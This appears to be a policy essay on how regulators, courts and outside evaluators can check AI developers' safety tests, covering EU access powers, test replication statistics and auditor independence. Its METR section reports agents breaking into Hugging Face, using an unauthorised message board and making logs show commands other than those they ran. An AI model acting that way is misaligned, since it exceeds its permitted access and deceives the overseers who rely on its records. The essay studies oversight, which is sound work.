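European law now gives a regulator very broad access, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model. It may check whether the company is meeting its obligations if the documents and information it requested are insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states.

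The Commission can then request access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. It would be good to ask for the records listed above then, since they may show what access the evaluators need.

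Article 92 itself mentions only access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, spells out what this can mean. Under its Article 2:

- Access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs.
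- It may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can go further.
- The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".
- The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and for the volume of requests.
- It may require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

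The access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights if those aims don't justify it. Companies may also dispute the meaning of "materially". For example, it is unclear whether a limit on requests that doubles the length of a test would count as material.

Uuk had asked for two additions that Article 2 doesn't contain. The first was an explicit right to versions of the model without safeguards. If the company's employees use such a version, employee-level access should cover it. If none exists, it is less clear that the company has to make one, although the Commission could try to make one itself using the weights. Uuk also wanted the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk. Article 2 leaves the length to the Commission, so whether evaluations are long enough will depend on how much time it asks for.

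In May 2026, two months before it adopted the regulation, the Commission was relying on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI had offered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, which the Commission welcomed. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, but it had no access to that model and would not say whether it had asked for any. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly, although it has no AI regulation to enforce.

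The Commission's enforcement powers began only that August, so it could not have fined a company for refusing in May, but it can now. Voluntary access will probably still be quicker, and a company that expects a formal request has more reason to offer access before then. A plaintiff in a lawsuit has no such power and has to ask the judge, who may order a review of source code under strict conditions.

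### The developers' objections

Developers have reasonable grounds for caution about sharing records and model access. Their prompts, harnesses and training methods are trade secrets. Somebody who steals the weights of a leading model can run it without any safeguards. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain dangerous information. These concerns justify limiting who sees a record and where they see it, but they don't justify withholding it from everybody.

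The usual way to protect trade secrets is to limit access to a small group of people bound to confidentiality. Under the implementing regulation, outside experts must commit to keeping what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. A company that later faces preliminary findings has a right to see the Commission's file, which may contain other firms' documents. To protect secrets in the file, the regulation gives the company itself redacted copies and lets only a few named outside lawyers and technical experts see almost everything. The Commission may require them to view some of it at its premises.

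Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for private audits, such as showing some material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the penetration testers they hire to break into their systems. For material too sensitive to share directly, they suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. That seems better than nothing, but the auditors would depend on the AI's reading of evidence they can't see.

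The security objection is strongest for model weights. When a journalist asked the Commission in May how it would protect access to a powerful model, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights, though. They can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on computers with no outside connection. But the developer controls those computers and could watch the evaluation.

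A protected computing enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read, could reduce that problem. The developer would load the weights and the evaluator would load the test questions, and neither would see the other's files. An enclave is harder to set up than a locked room, and evaluators can't freely examine the weights inside it, so it would suit a fixed test like the 300 requests better than an open-ended investigation.

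To check a test with hazardous content, such as a biology test, a regulator needs at least a few staff with both the clearance and the expertise to read the questions. The developer can black out details for other readers. One of STREAM's examples hides the pathogen and the genetic changes but keeps the task's structure, so readers can still see how demanding it is. If even that would reveal too much, STREAM lets the developer give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement should list what the party examined, because "we reviewed the evidence" could describe a cursory review.

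### METR's access to OpenAI's logs

An investigation in summer 2026 shows what good access to logs looks like, and what can still go wrong. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received:

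- about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their unedited reasoning
- over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and further datasets on request
- the use of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters to analyse all this, at up to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted that its data were incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The original plan was a single two-day visit, in which METR would have seen only the first, narrower set.

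METR then checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself. They also lacked times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct.

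In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in altering a log afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. A developer should therefore keep its test logs where the model under test can't reach them, and an outsider should ask whether the developer did so.

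METR had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its staff to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that METR took some time to notice, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had done something malicious. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A regulator that receives thousands of transcripts will face the same problem, and should have people read at least a random sample in full.

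OpenAI also set limits on the investigation and on what METR could publish. It chose the dates under review, and its own handling of the incident was out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the outline of the terms. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the public report discloses. METR also admits it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

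According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have broader access, so that they can run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. That could mean retraining the model, which for a leading model may be too expensive to do after every incident.

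## Repeating the developer's tests

An outsider with the records and access to the model can rerun the developer's test in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Check | What changes | What an outsider learns | With the 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing, apart from chance | Whether the developer reported the number correctly | Send the same requests to the same version and use the same grader |
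| Replication | The tasks, the staff or both | Whether the finding holds beyond the original test | Have other experts write 300 new requests about the same harms |
| Robustness check | One test condition at a time | How fragile the finding is | Spread each request over several messages, or translate it |

A rerun rarely gives exactly the same score, because models generate words partly at random. An outsider who doubts only the grading can have people regrade the 300 saved answers without rerunning the model. This is inexpensive and still possible after the company has withdrawn the model.

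### Why a rerun can repeat a mistake

If the 300 requests were too easy the first time, they will be too easy again, and if the grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, it will probably miss it again. The rerun then produces the same wrong result, which looks more convincing because the two numbers match. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests would have rejected the same correct solutions no matter who ran them.

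Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. Programs called verifiers check whether the model succeeded. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page now lists version 4.1, which has the same tasks but updated verifiers. Anyone who reruns version 4.0 exactly will use the old verifiers, including any faults that the update fixed.

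New tasks can expose problems that rerunning the same test would repeat. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

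Astra was still well ahead in the replication, but scores were lower than in the original test. The drop can't be attributed entirely to memorization, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Rerunning the original test would not have raised either possibility.

### The procedure

The outsider and the developer should settle most of the plan before anyone sees a new result.

1. *Fix the model version.* Both sides record the exact identifier, the settings, the filters and any fallback model. OpenAI notes that it ran its GPT tests in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently, so the parties have to choose which of these they are testing.
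2. *Agree what difference would matter.* For the 300 requests, this might be 2 percentage points. If the parties choose the figure afterwards, each will choose the one that suits it.
3. *Hold back hidden tasks.* The outsider writes new requests and shows the developer the categories of harm, but not the requests. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, since a company's preferred metric may be the problem.
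4. *Run the old and new tasks together.* Running them in the same period, in random order, makes it less likely that an update to the model will affect only one set.
5. *Compare the results.* The report should give the difference with its interval, and should not stop at whether the two scores "match".
6. *Explain the gap.* The outsider changes one thing at a time, starting with whatever is cheapest.

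Swapping graders is usually an easy first step. The developer's grader marks the answers from the outsider's test, and the outsider's grader marks those from the developer's test. If the outsider's grader finds as many failures in the developer's set as in the outsider's, the two sides mark differently, and the outsider's requests were probably no harder. If both graders find more failures in the outsider's set, a difference in the tasks or the model version is the more likely cause.

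The developer should then get a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, along with safeguards against the company influencing the conclusions.

### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose that a developer finds 6 harmful answers in 300 requests, and an outsider finds 15 in 300 new ones. The rates are 2% and 5%, a difference of 3 percentage points. For independent samples, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

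difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of requests. The square root is about 1.5 points, so the interval is roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points.

That interval barely excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation in the formula, gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. An expert for either side could therefore truthfully tell a court that a standard method supports their client. The outsider's requests probably drew out more failures, but the evidence is weak, and it is weaker still if the requests share templates.

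The parties had agreed that a difference of 2 points would matter. The interval contains values above and below 2, so the replication neither confirmed nor refuted the developer's finding. Even identical results would not have confirmed it, because the samples were too small. With 6 failures in each test, the interval would run from −2.2 to +2.2 points, so a difference of more than 2 points would still be possible. If the true rates were 2% and 5%, two 300-request tests would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require almost 600 requests in each test.

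This formula does not apply when both tests use the *same* 300 requests, because the two samples are no longer independent. The useful evidence is in the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose all 6 requests that failed originally were among the 15 that failed later. Then 9 requests changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If none of the original 6 had failed again, 15 would have changed from safe to harmful and 6 from harmful to safe, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 8%. The totals are the same in both cases, so an outsider needs the results for each request to tell them apart.

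For the developer with no failures in 300 requests, an outsider would have to find at least 6 failures in 300 new requests for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's test.

### GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran all 66 tasks three times, for 198 attempts, and got an average of 59.1%. The 1.2-point gap equals two or three attempts. Chance alone could move a score based on 198 attempts by as much as 7 points either way, so its result supports OpenAI's number.

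Both companies also published scores for other models:

| Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | +1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | +2.6 |

OpenAI's table gives OpenAI's models lower scores than Artificial Analysis' results do, and Anthropic's models higher ones. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis' results. Four differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that OpenAI inflated its own result.

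The harness had a larger effect than the change of tester. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it scored 56%, against 59% in the company's usual setup. That difference is much smaller than the harness gap on ARC-AGI-3, but differences of this size can still affect which company appears to be ahead. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3% in OpenAI's comparison and 88.0% in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, so it led by 4.5 or 0.8 points, depending on which Claude score is used.

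Anyone comparing two scores should first check that they measure the same thing. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis gives a main score of 68.5%, which includes partial credit. Artificial Analysis also reports that Astra completed 41.6% of tasks in full without breaking a rule, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's result on the coding test DeepSWE held up less well. OpenAI's table puts Astra slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 74.1% to 72.7%, but Artificial Analysis found Astra behind, by 68% to 72%. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, while Artificial Analysis ran both at the maximum, which could explain some of the reversal. Neither table is enough evidence to claim that Astra improved on this test.

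### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that a model has to take over in a 32-step attack, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic then gave the Institute a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

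The newer checkpoint had twice as many successes, but a gap at least this large would turn up about 37% of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good. A 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the newer checkpoint could be somewhat worse or much better. The Institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 30% to 60%.

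The Institute also bases its view that the newer checkpoint is stronger on a second simulated network, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one failed to complete. This difference alone could also be chance (even 0 in 10 against 3 in 10 would not be statistically significant), but both results favor the newer checkpoint. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data than counting only complete attacks.

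Numbers this small can also change for the same model. On 5 May, Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had finished the first network in 2 of 10 runs, but the Institute later reported 3 of 10. An outsider should ask whether a changed figure comes from a new set of runs, runs added to the old set, or a rescoring of the old runs.

This uncertainty matters to a regulator only if the claim is about how often the model succeeds, because three successes already prove that it can take over such a network.

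### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external filters for these tests. Neither repeated the other's tests exactly, so the exercise resembles a replication with new tasks and new staff. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

OpenAI (2025) tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, using 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the automated grader had caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his discrimination from prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but marked Opus 4's explanation of how to screen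 tenants lawfully and equally as a failure. Rerunning the test with the same grader would probably have reproduced the gap.

OpenAI also reused conversations that its testers had designed to break OpenAI's own models to test the Claude models, which did well, even better than o3. OpenAI acknowledged that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Claude models may have other weaknesses that those conversations don't test. The same limitation applies when a regulator reuses attacks from one company's test on another company's model.

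Anthropic's half of the exercise, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), used a text-only setup that Anthropic had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because of that setup. The researchers don't think this changed their findings on misuse or on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but it made the most complex tests hard to interpret.

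Despite these problems, some broad findings agreed with what the developers already believed. Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in most of its tests, and OpenAI said this matched its internal results. But the finding depended partly on the method, because o3 no longer did better than the Claude models when Bowman and colleagues used a different automated investigator.

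The two companies exchanged results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much organising, but think that publishing test materials would let many more outsiders run such tests. That seems right for tests of general behaviour, though publishing wouldn't suit tests that need to stay hidden.

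Rivals still test each other's models outside joint exercises. For its Astra launch, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Astra came first. The result may be correct, but OpenAI wrote the test, supplied the grader and was selling one of the products.

### Obstacles

A company can update a model without changing its name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. To detect an unannounced update, an outsider can send the same requests at the start, middle and end of the test. Because the answers vary even without an update, the outsider has to look for a change in the pattern, such as a jump in refusals, and will miss small changes.

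Companies also withdraw old models as newer ones replace them, so a lawsuit can easily outlast the model it concerns. By the time a judge orders a new test, the only version on sale may be one that nobody in the case used.

Cost depends heavily on the kind of test. At Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15, and most of the expense would be the time people spend checking them. Tests of agents can cost far more. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost of one ARC-AGI-3 run at $20,700 for Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, so 40 attempts with each of two checkpoints could use 8 billion. An outsider with a limited budget should usually spend it on properly repeating the few tests that the safety claim depends on.

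Hidden tasks become less useful if the developer sees them. When an outsider sends them to a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them, unless the outsider has unlogged access of the kind the European Commission can demand. Artificial Analysis now gives tests with private questions or answers 45% of the weight in its main index, up from 40%. A regulator could go further and keep a reserve of tasks it has never sent to any company, to use only when a result is disputed.

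### A duty to preserve models

In American civil cases, the parties generally have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That general duty doesn't settle which parts of an AI product count as the evidence. Keeping the weights alone would not be enough, since the same weights can give different answers with another instruction or filter. A useful duty would cover:

- the weights of every version that the company tested or released, including any version without safeguards that it used in its tests
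- the standing instructions, sampling settings and tools
- the filters, with the thresholds at which they block an answer, and any fallback models
- the software that runs the model, and a record of the hardware
- the harness, the test tasks and copies of any outside websites or services that the test relied on
- the grader, which may itself be a model that another company can retire
- a dated record of which users received which version

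The duty would also need to last for a set period. A fixed minimum for every released version, perhaps several years, would protect people who don't yet know they have a claim. A court or regulator could extend it for a version involved in a dispute. If another company owns the grader or a fallback model, the developer would have to get that company's agreement in advance or keep enough human-marked answers to calibrate a replacement.

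Storage shouldn't be a serious burden. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Keeping such a model running for customers is expensive, so the duty should only require the company to be able to restart it within a set time. The company would also have to prove that it restored the right model. It could deposit a cryptographic hash of the files when it releases the model, then send the restored version some old requests and compare its answers with the saved ones.

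Companies may object that an old model remains dangerous if stolen. They could keep the archive offline and under their own control, and let outsiders test the restored model on company premises. A company that withdrew a model because it was harmful would still have to keep a copy, since people are most likely to sue over that model.

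## Who does the checking and how independent they are

A second tester may have as much reason as the developer to find nothing wrong. If a developer pays a firm to repeat its test, and the firm hopes to be hired again next year, the firm has an interest in a favorable result, even if its staff are honest. An independent evaluator is a tester with no ownership, employment or financial tie to the developer that could sway the result. Few evaluators fully meet that definition, so a court or regulator should ask who pays them, who chose them, who sees their draft and who may publish it.

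### Five kinds of evaluator

The table gives the usual arrangements, though individual agreements differ.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses | Who sees the draft | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, but the company may have to agree to give access | Often the company, to check for secrets and errors | The institute, within the terms of access |
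| Expert appointed by a regulator | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, since the expert owes it confidentiality |
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the contract names |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | So far, the developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator, often after the developer has removed secrets |
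| Outside researcher | A university, a grant or nobody | The researcher | Nobody has to | The researcher |

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, but it may need their goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, can test unreleased models only if companies let it. The UK government may also want the country's AI industry to do well. An institute may also lack the resources to do the checking. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting of American models before release and names the US government's institute, CAISI, as one body that could do it, but adds that observers across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed and under-resourced.

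Auditors hired by the developer have the most obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the audits.

Evaluators can be under pressure to please a developer even if it doesn't pay them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". An evaluator that upsets a developer may not get access next time, which for a small nonprofit could matter as much as losing a fee.

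Outside researchers are the freest to publish but usually have the least access. Most can use only what a customer can, and trying to break a model's safeguards may violate the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for good-faith safety research. Researchers also have an incentive to report failures, because a striking failure gets more attention than a clean result. A court should therefore ask them about discarded runs, as it would the developer.

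People also move between these groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53. None of this suggests that anyone biased their work. But in a field this small, an auditor may be hoping for a job at the developer, and a list of current employers won't show that.

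### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with no ties to a company may still have to take much of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much. The last column of the table shows how the levels apply to the 300 requests.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines one system | "The model refused all 300 requests, if the company gave us the right version and complete records." |
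| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | "We looked for discarded runs and found none, and the company followed its own release procedure." |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust, and covers the relevant systems, processes and risks as a whole | "We confirmed the important facts ourselves, but could not exclude a well-organised deception." |
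| AAL-4 | Has enough access and verification to rule out materially significant deception | "The company did not hide failed runs or give us a different model." |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

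Auditors cannot currently rule out that a leading AI company has deceived them in some important way. If a lawsuit depends on whether the developer hid test runs, a clean audit is only modest evidence that it didn't. Subpoenas, sworn testimony and the computing bills would probably give the court better evidence.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not the safety of the model. An auditor could reach AAL-4 and conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertises "AAL-2 audited" without publishing the findings therefore tells its customers very little about how safe its model is.

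Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if governments adopted the proposal. The scale is still useful, because auditors who use it must state what they took on trust.

### Experts appointed by the European Commission

When the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model under Article 92, Article 3 of the 2026 implementing regulation sets out how it must judge their independence. The European Commission has to take into account:

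- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission

Each expert must also file a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

Article 3 doesn't automatically exclude anybody. If an evaluator worked for the developer eight months ago, the Commission must consider that tie but may still appoint them. It must also consider contracts with other providers, presumably because a competitor's contractor might gain from a bad result. A strict ban on such contracts would exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing leading models. The flexible wording avoids this, but it makes the outcome depend on the Commission's judgement. The term "resources" could cover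 more than money, such as the free use of its models that OpenAI gave METR.

The company can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

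Article 3 gives only providers this right to object. A provider will object to an expert it considers hostile but has no reason to object to one who is too friendly. A user group or a rival could write to the Commission but would have no formal standing under the article. Publishing the declarations of interest would help.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. If the case later leads to preliminary findings against the company, the company gets at least 21 days to answer them in writing.

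These rules don't cover the outside evaluators that companies choose for themselves under the Code of Practice. The AI Office is developing a system to score those evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal at a workshop in July 2026. The Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Its report on the workshop, published in October, gives its current views, which may change. A score would be more informative than the word "independent" in a model report if the Office publishes the separate scores, because a single total could let strong technical skills make up for a financial tie.

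### State rules on auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary status for "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to Mondaq. The main restrictions on registered auditors are about independence:

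- They may not do an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign a person who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

Under the second rule, a firm that helped write the 300 requests could not later audit that test. Under the third, the manager who ran the test could not leave the company and audit it six months later. The third rule covers only moves from the developer to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period in the other direction, so that auditors can't go straight to a job at a company they have just assessed.

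The first rule presumably doesn't count an ordinary audit fee as a disqualifying interest, since that would rule out almost every commercial auditor. The law therefore still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor.

Every report must describe the audit's scope, results, limitations and proposed remedies, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which should help plaintiffs who sue long after a release. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General.

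A covered audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only sends a model 300 requests and reports the answers may not be doing a covered audit, so it might not have to register. Before giving any weight to an auditor's registration, a court should check whether the work in dispute was a covered audit.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the register and begin registering auditors. A Mondaq article gives that date in its list of deadlines but 1 May 2027 elsewhere. In the order, 1 May 2027 is the SB 813 deadline for the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations.

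Those criteria will matter a great deal, because SB 813 sets few qualifications for applicants. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and can identify and manage conflicts of interest. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained in August that the bill did not require minimum experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of the applicant's methods. The criticism seems fair, though the agency can still add such requirements. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding that bears on their independence.

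Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, a year before California requires auditors to register. An auditor who checks compliance only with Illinois law would apparently not need to be on California's register, even if the developer is Californian.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period, with access close to an employee's. They can watch a test as it happens, see which runs staff discard, and raise a problem before release. An auditor who arrives six months later has to reconstruct all of this from files. But embedded evaluators may come to see the company's staff as colleagues rather than as a client, and the company can usually end the arrangement.

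Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices.

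Both promises are voluntary. NPR notes that, without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. A regulator should ask for the contract before relying on an embedded evaluator's approval. The important terms are whether the evaluator can stay if the company objects to a finding, and whether it may tell a regulator about a danger without the company's permission.

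California considered requiring all large developers to have verification organisations on site. The September executive order called for recommendations by 16 November on this and on whether outsiders should verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The governor's office released the resulting report, dated 16 November, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the release announcing the report, calls for compulsory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, but does not list on-site embedding among the main recommendations.

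The proposals would still change several of the arrangements in the first table. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into test procedures, assess companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. A developer could no longer hide a bad result from the state by editing the report. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough, and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

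Companies would apparently keep paying the auditors' fees. The report proposes a surcharge on those fees to fund a public computing service, which suggests that the state could collect the fees as well and pay the auditors itself. The recommendations need legislation, and California's legislators don't return until 7 December.

### The Gujarat experiment

Critics of private auditing often point to the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the firms that issued them. The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* made that comparison in 2025 about an earlier version of SB 813. A field experiment on pollution audits in India offers better evidence because it tested the effect of changing who chooses and pays the auditor.

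The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned some of the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

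- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- A second team went back to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. These are back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The real share, according to the back-checks, was about 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because the reports were more honest.

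The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how their work is organised, and AI developers choose and pay auditors much as Gujarat's plants did. But it would be a mistake to expect the same 80% effect from a similar reform in AI.

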